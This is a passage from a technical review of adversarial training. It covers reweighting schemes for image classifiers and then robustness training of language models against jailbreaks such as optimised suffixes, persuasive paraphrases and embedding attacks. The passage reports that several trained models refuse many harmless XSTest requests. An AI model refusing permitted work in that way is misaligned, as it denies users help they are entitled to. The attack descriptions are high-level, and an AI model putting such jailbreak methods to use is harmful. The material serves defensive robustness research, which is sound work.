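Reweighting has worked better with TRADES, which includes a natural loss in its objective. The table compares ordinary TRADES with reweighted versions on CIFAR-10. The results for the GAIRAT and MAIL weights come from Wang, Liu and colleagues, and those for the vulnerability-aware weights come from Fakorede and colleagues.

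| Weights and network | Natural accuracy, TRADES → reweighted | AutoAttack, TRADES → reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, ResNet-18 | 84.00% → 78.52% | 48.10% → 44.40% |
| MAIL, ResNet-18 | 84.00% → 81.84% | 48.10% → 50.60% |
| MAIL, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.36% → 84.00% | 53.40% → 53.90% |
| Vulnerability-aware, ResNet-18 | 83.56% → 82.03% | 48.32% → 51.03% |
| Vulnerability-aware, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.20% → 84.95% | 53.09% → 54.55% |

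The GAIRAT paper reported that its version of TRADES gained nearly seven points under 20-step PGD. That version lost 3.7 points under AutoAttack and was also less accurate on clean images.

The successful versions weight the KL term, whereas GAIRAT weights the natural loss. This may be why GAIRAT fails, but its weights are also much steeper than those MAIL uses with TRADES. No experiment here tests the two explanations separately.

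Natural accuracy fell in every row, so part of each gain may come from trading natural accuracy for robustness. This is likely for the vulnerability-aware method, which weights the KL term more heavily than its baseline does. Fakorede and colleagues multiply that term by 5 and give every image a weight of at least 1.6, so the total coefficient is at least 8 once reweighting begins. Their ordinary TRADES baseline uses 4 for the ResNet-18 and 6 for the WideResNet. A fairer baseline would raise the coefficient by the same amount for all images.

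There is some evidence that the weights do more than this. When Fakorede and colleagues weighted the KL term by confidence alone, the ResNet-18 reached 77.95% natural accuracy and 49.95% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the full weight, it reached 82.03% and 51.03%.

The GAIRAT paper also reports one AutoAttack result of its own. It modified a version of TRADES that trains on 500,000 extra images, and accuracy went from 59.53% to 59.64%, or 11 more test images out of 10,000. The modified loss is

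L(θ, x, y) + β · [ w · KL for the PGD example + (1 − w) · KL for the CW example ]

The two weights add up to 1 for every image, so the weighting doesn't make any image count more than another. The weight w determines which attack the model trains on for each image, much as LRAT gives each attack its own weight. This result therefore provides little evidence about whether images near the boundary should count for more.

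None of these comparisons includes the plain mixed loss or a version that weights only its adversarial part. The TRADES results make the weighted version worth testing, because it too would not down-weight any image's natural loss.

### Hard images can also do harm

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether the hardest images should get extra weight. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, then removed 10,000 of the 50,000.

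| Training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images made the network more robust, whereas GAIRAT would give many of the same images its largest weights. The gain of 1.6 points is small compared with the differences between attacks in the earlier tables, but other experiments support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training reached 77.60% natural accuracy, almost as high as with the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training reached 39.56% robust accuracy with the easiest images but only 8.68% with the hardest, which is below the 10% expected from guessing. The hard images therefore contained patterns that helped with clean images but failed under attack, and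 were not mostly mislabelled or useless.

Networks seem to memorise such images. When Lee and colleagues included the 5,000 hardest images in adversarial training, the network classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, compared with none when they left those images out. Some of this gap arises because they chose images that networks tend to get wrong. But giving these images random labels barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, so their correct labels added little.

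This account conflicts with the GAIRAT paper's view that robust overfitting happens because hard images have too little influence. Lee and colleagues tracked easy and hard images after the learning rate dropped. Accuracy on the easy images barely changed. Robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall. If memorising hard images causes the overfitting, giving them more weight should make it worse.

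Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical model in which adding hard images always lowers robust accuracy. They assume that hard images contain no features that both survive an attack and generalize to new images. This assumes most of what they conclude, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

Wang, Zou and colleagues found that misclassified images are important for robustness. This seems to contradict this work, but both results could be right. Wang, Zou and colleagues kept those images in training without perturbing them, while Lee and colleagues removed them. Unlike a removed image, an unperturbed hard image can still teach the network patterns that an attacker can exploit.

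Removing hard images reduces natural accuracy, and robustness began to decline when Lee and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the training set. The best cut-off also depends on the perturbation budget. They propose keeping the hard images but softening their labels, which means spreading some of the probability over all classes instead of assigning it all to the true class. Harder images get softer labels. They report that this makes use of hard images while avoiding their harmful effect.

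#### Weights that fall as the loss rises

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) goes further and gives less weight to the most damaging adversarial examples. Its weights are proportional to exp(−c · L), where c is a positive constant, whereas distributionally robust optimisation uses exp(L/r). With c = 1, the weight before rescaling is the probability of the true class after the attack, which is 0.992 for the clear cat, 0.354 for the faint cat and 0.002 for the misclassified cat.

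They choose these weights because they want the network to have a high probability of withstanding a small random perturbation of the image, which is a different kind of robustness from a guarantee against the worst perturbation. Their attack samples harmful perturbations more often than harmless ones, and the weights correct for this imbalance. In the idealised form of the method, the correction is exact, and the objective becomes the average loss over random perturbations. They report consistent gains on this measure, including when they add the weights to ordinary PGD training.

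This is not evidence that the same weights would help against AutoAttack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM, a much weaker attack.

### Unequal protection between classes

AutoAttack accuracy weights every test image equally. It shows that GAIRAT and MAIL reduce average robustness, but not how well they resist an attacker who chooses vulnerable inputs, the threat that motivated Zeng and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' theorem suggests that equal weighting still ranks models correctly if the attacker can favour any individual image up to some limit. The theorem does not cover an attacker restricted to one class, such as someone who needs a picture of a cat to be misclassified, and two networks with the same average accuracy under attack could have very different accuracy on attacked cat images.

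Such differences between classes are large. Fakorede and colleagues cite results for CIFAR-10 in which ordinary training gave 89% accuracy on cats and 96% on ships. After adversarial training, accuracy under PGD attack was 17% on cats and 59% on ships. They suggest that cats suffer because they share many features with dogs, so the boundary between the two classes lies close to both.

Weighting images individually can give some classes more weight than others, even without a list of weak classes. When Fakorede and colleagues added up their weights by class, cats had the largest total and cars the smallest. Sow and colleagues measured the effect on the most vulnerable 30% of classes. Here "doubly robust" refers to the version of their method that scored highest under AutoAttack.

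| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD, all classes | PGD, weakest 30% of classes | AutoAttack, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-adversarial | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 55.12% | 37.30% | 44.08% |
| Doubly robust | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |

The weakest classes gain about nine to twelve points, more than the average class. But Sow and colleagues measured those classes only with PGD, which overestimates the robustness of reweighted networks. The doubly robust network's average score is 12.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 4.1 points lower for all-adversarial training. If both drops are the same size for the weakest classes, their gain shrinks from 11.8 points to 3.8. Running AutoAttack on each class would show how much they actually gain.

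Some correction is most needed when the training data are unbalanced. When Sow and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had far fewer images, all-adversarial training scored only 6.25% under PGD on the weakest classes. GAIRAT raised this to 16.9%, but its overall accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.43%, compared with 39.55% for the baseline. The doubly robust method reached 17.19% on the weakest classes and 40.06% overall under AutoAttack.

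## How is the same mixture used to train language models?

For language models, the adversarial loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests under attack, and the natural loss trains it to answer ordinary requests. Attacks succeed far less often against models trained on this mixture, but many of these models also refuse harmless requests that look harmful. These mistaken refusals barely show up in scores on standard knowledge tests.

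The two losses conflict more directly for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier should give an image the same label with and without the perturbation, but a language model should refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. A model that refused everything would have a very low adversarial loss but be useless, so training on that loss alone works only if something else preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

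### What replaces the perturbation budget?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Its layers transform the embeddings into activations. Attacks used in training can alter the tokens, the embeddings or the activations.

| What the attack changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|
| Text | A fixed number of added tokens, or paraphrases that keep the original request |
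| Input embeddings | The Euclidean distance ε that each token's embedding may move |
| Internal activations | A separate Euclidean limit at each attacked layer |

Real users can only change the text, but searching through possible texts is slow. R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on text suffixes that an algorithm has optimised. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network for each adversarial example, while ten gradient steps on the embeddings need 20.

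Xhonneux and colleagues found that resistance to altered embeddings largely carried over to text attacks, even though the altered embeddings usually match no real text. Across their models, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under suffix attacks at 0.99, although the reported p-value implies that they compared only about four models. When they repeated the training without any attack, it gave essentially no protection.

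Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified network that infers a linear rule from examples in its input. They prove an upper limit on the network's error when an attacker alters those examples, and show that this limit falls as training allows larger perturbations of the embeddings. However, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, under their formula the network's predictions also shrink towards zero for every input as the allowed perturbations grow. The network therefore becomes harder to attack partly because it responds less to its input, much as a language model can become safer by refusing every request.

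### Continuous adversarial training, term by term

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). It minimises

0.5 · [−log p(refusal | attacked request)] + 0.5 · log p(harmful reply | attacked request) + 1 · [−log p(answer | ordinary request)]

The training loss has three terms. The first makes a fixed, one-sentence refusal more likely, and the second makes a particular harmful reply less likely. Both are computed under the same perturbation, which is chosen to make that harmful reply as likely as possible. The third term is the natural loss, known in this literature as the utility loss, and is computed on ordinary conversations without a perturbation.

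The weights on the two adversarial terms add up to 1, and the natural loss also has a weight of 1, so the adversarial share a is 0.5. This assumes that training averages each loss over its own set of requests, as the formula does. If training averaged over the whole batch instead, the share would be 0.125, because each batch contains seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.

The second term has no lower limit, which lets it overwhelm the natural loss. Suppose the model gives the harmful reply a probability of 10% and the right answer to an ordinary request a probability of 40%. Reducing the harmful reply to 0.1% lowers the total loss by 2.3. That would pay for a fall in the probability of the right answer from 40% to 4%. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this term dominate in early experiments, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost flatten each adversarial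 term once it falls below a threshold, −5 for the harmful reply and 0.5 for the refusal. (The printed formula has the condition the wrong way round and flattens the terms above the threshold.)

### Attacking the internal activations

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses similar refusal terms but also perturbs the activations at four layers, only at the positions of the user's request and not those of the reply.

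They tried two natural loss terms. For Llama-2, they alternated adversarial training with training on ordinary conversations, as in CAT. For Llama-3, they penalised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's on ordinary requests, and found that this generally worked better. Unlike the KL term in TRADES, this penalty compares two models on the same unaltered request.

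On Llama-3-8B, the method cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 19.7% to 0.9%. When the attacker supplied the beginning of the model's reply, success fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training without perturbations lowered these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so the model got much of the improvement without an attack in training. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

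### Dependence on the training attack

Like image classifiers, language models often resist the attack they trained on but fail against others. *MixAT* (2025) compares several training attacks on the open model Zephyr-7B. Its own method paraphrases a harmful request to make it more persuasive, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. By default, half of the training batches use these perturbed paraphrases, and the other half use perturbed versions of the original requests.

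The table shows the success rates of two attacks on 40 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of seven kinds of attack succeeds. AutoAttack uses a similar rule for images.

| Attack in training | Persuasive paraphrases | Optimised suffixes | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Optimised suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
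| Embeddings only | 47.5% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases and embeddings (MixAT) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| The same, with some suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on a single kind of attack left at least three-quarters of the requests vulnerable to some other attack. MixAT reduced this to 15%, even though its training did not include most of the test attacks. Perturbing the embeddings of paraphrases also worked better than alternating between paraphrases and embedding attacks at eight of the nine proportions tested.

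The attacks also have to be recomputed as the model changes during training. When training used only attacks computed on the original model, the last figure rose from 15% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 55% for Llama-3-8B.

With only 40 requests, each one changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The attacks are also partly random. Three rounds against the same CAT network succeeded on 40%, 55% and 70% of the requests, while three rounds against MixAT succeeded on between 12.5% and 17.5%. In a test with 240 requests and no suffix attack, the success rates were 56.2% against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT.

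One-step training has had less scrutiny. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single step on the embeddings protected a small model about as well as ten steps, but they tested this only against optimised suffixes. Ruling out a failure like catastrophic overfitting would require testing against a wider range of attacks.

### Refusing harmless requests

The next table shows results for larger models before and after MixAT training. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests used to test whether models refuse too much. MT-Bench grades open-ended conversations, and its scores here are out of 100.

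| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest requests answered | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8% → 59.1% | 73.3 → 55.6 | 98.0% → 40.0% | 90.0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7% → 75.6% | 85.3 → 62.3 | 99.2% → 40.4% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% → 80.7% | 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8% → 47.2% | 100% → 7.5% |

All three models kept most of their knowledge but refused more than half of the XSTest requests, which MMLU scores alone would not have shown.

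Evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in normal use. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can refuse most requests in chat and still score well without the template. When they added the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

The choice of harmless requests also affects the measured compliance rate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their Llama-3 models answered 99.8% of harmless requests that another language model had written to resemble the harmful ones. *MixAT* tested a network released by Sheshadri and colleagues and found that it answered 63.6% of the requests in XSTest. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measures compliance on both XSTest and a broader set of everyday instructions.

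Many of the refusals follow superficial patterns in the training data, where the harmful requests are mostly blunt commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 network refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely, and that it treated harmful requests the same way. The network had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Label leaking is a similar failure in image classifiers.

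*CHASE* (2026) trains a model on attacks discovered by reinforcement learning and finds a different pattern. The model answered more than 60% of XSTest requests in factual categories but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. Many real attacks use role-play or fiction, so *CHASE* treats these refusals as a drawback of resisting such attacks.

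XSTest results can also vary greatly between training runs. Zephyr models from three MixAT runs answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the requests, although attacks succeeded on 12.5% of the harmful requests each time. Small differences between methods on this test therefore mean little.

### What happens without the natural loss?

Mazeika and colleagues found the natural loss necessary to stop a model from refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues then removed the ordinary conversations in a second method, CAPO, by changing the adversarial loss. CAPO compares the new model with the original one and measures how much the preference for refusing over giving the harmful reply has grown, as a difference h in log-probabilities. Its loss is based on

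(h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so strengthening the preference beyond that point does not reduce the loss. The target replaces the thresholds in CAT and keeps the new model close to the original.

The small model Phi-3-mini answered 90% of 40 harmless requests when trained with CAPO and 65% when trained with CAT. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 0% of the time against the CAPO version and 40% against the CAT version. Both versions of Gemma-2B answered all 40 requests, but optimised suffixes succeeded more often against the CAPO version (17.5%) than the CAT version (5%). Training on ordinary conversations is therefore not always necessary, but CAPO also differs from CAT in its adversarial loss and length of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing the natural loss.

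The coefficient β still controls a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. As Xhonneux and colleagues lowered it, suffix attacks became harder, but Gemma's MMLU accuracy fell from 38% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing.

Including many ordinary conversations does not guarantee a useful model either. Fu and Wang trained six models with CAT, using 56 ordinary requests in each batch of 64. They then measured each model's win rate, which is how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a fixed reference model. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 91% to 77%, even though Fu and Wang had relaxed the thresholds to preserve usefulness. With the original thresholds, Vicuna-7B's win rate was lower (24% instead of 37%), but Llama-3.1-8B's was higher (52% instead of 46%).

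Fu and Wang also tried weighting each adversarial term at 0.1 instead of 0.5, which lowered the adversarial share from 0.5 to 0.17. Vicuna's win rate rose from 37% to 65%, while the success rate of optimised suffixes rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. But Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. They also added a penalty on the embedding matrix in this version, so the results don't isolate the effect of the lower share.

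None of these experiments changes only the share of ordinary requests. They do not show whether the natural loss weakens resistance to strong attacks, as clean images did on ImageNet, or whether separate parameters for each kind of request would help.

The balance can also be adjusted without retraining. MixAT trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, and these weights can be scaled up or down afterward. Scaling them up made the Zephyr model more robust but less useful, and above their trained strength the model refused too much. Between half and full trained strength, the model had good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

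### Should harder prompts count for more?

CAT, CAPO and MixAT weight all harmful requests equally. WARDEN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, adds weights from distributionally robust optimisation to all three. The table shows the version that recalculates the strength of the weighting at every step. Attack success is the average over direct requests and three kinds of attack.

| Original method and model | Attack success, equal → reweighted | Harmless requests answered, equal → reweighted |
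|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Mistral-7B | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95.0% |
| CAPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| CAT, Llama-2-7B | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| CAT, Mistral-7B | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95.0% |
| CAT, Llama-3-8B | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

Reweighting reduced attack success in every row, with the largest reductions where the original method had left many requests vulnerable. With CAPO, however, it also made Zephyr refuse more than half of harmless requests, nearly all of which it had previously answered. This may be because CAPO has no ordinary conversations to counteract the extra emphasis on refusal, but the same method caused little harm on Mistral. Including ordinary conversations doesn't always prevent the problem. Another version of WARDEN, which learns the strength of the weighting gradually, reduced attack success on the CAT version of Llama-3-8B to zero,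 but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests.

On Mistral with CAPO, moderate reweighting worked best, and attacks succeeded more often when the weights could move further from equality. With one fixed setting, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, more often than with equal weights.

These results are more favourable than those for GAIRAT and MAIL on images, but the tests are less demanding. Zhang and colleagues did not use the persuasive paraphrases or the repeated rewriting that had broken many CAT models in *MixAT*'s tests. They also averaged results over attacks instead of counting the requests that at least one attack could break. On images, reweighting often lost its advantage under AutoAttack, and WARDEN has not yet been put through a comparable test.
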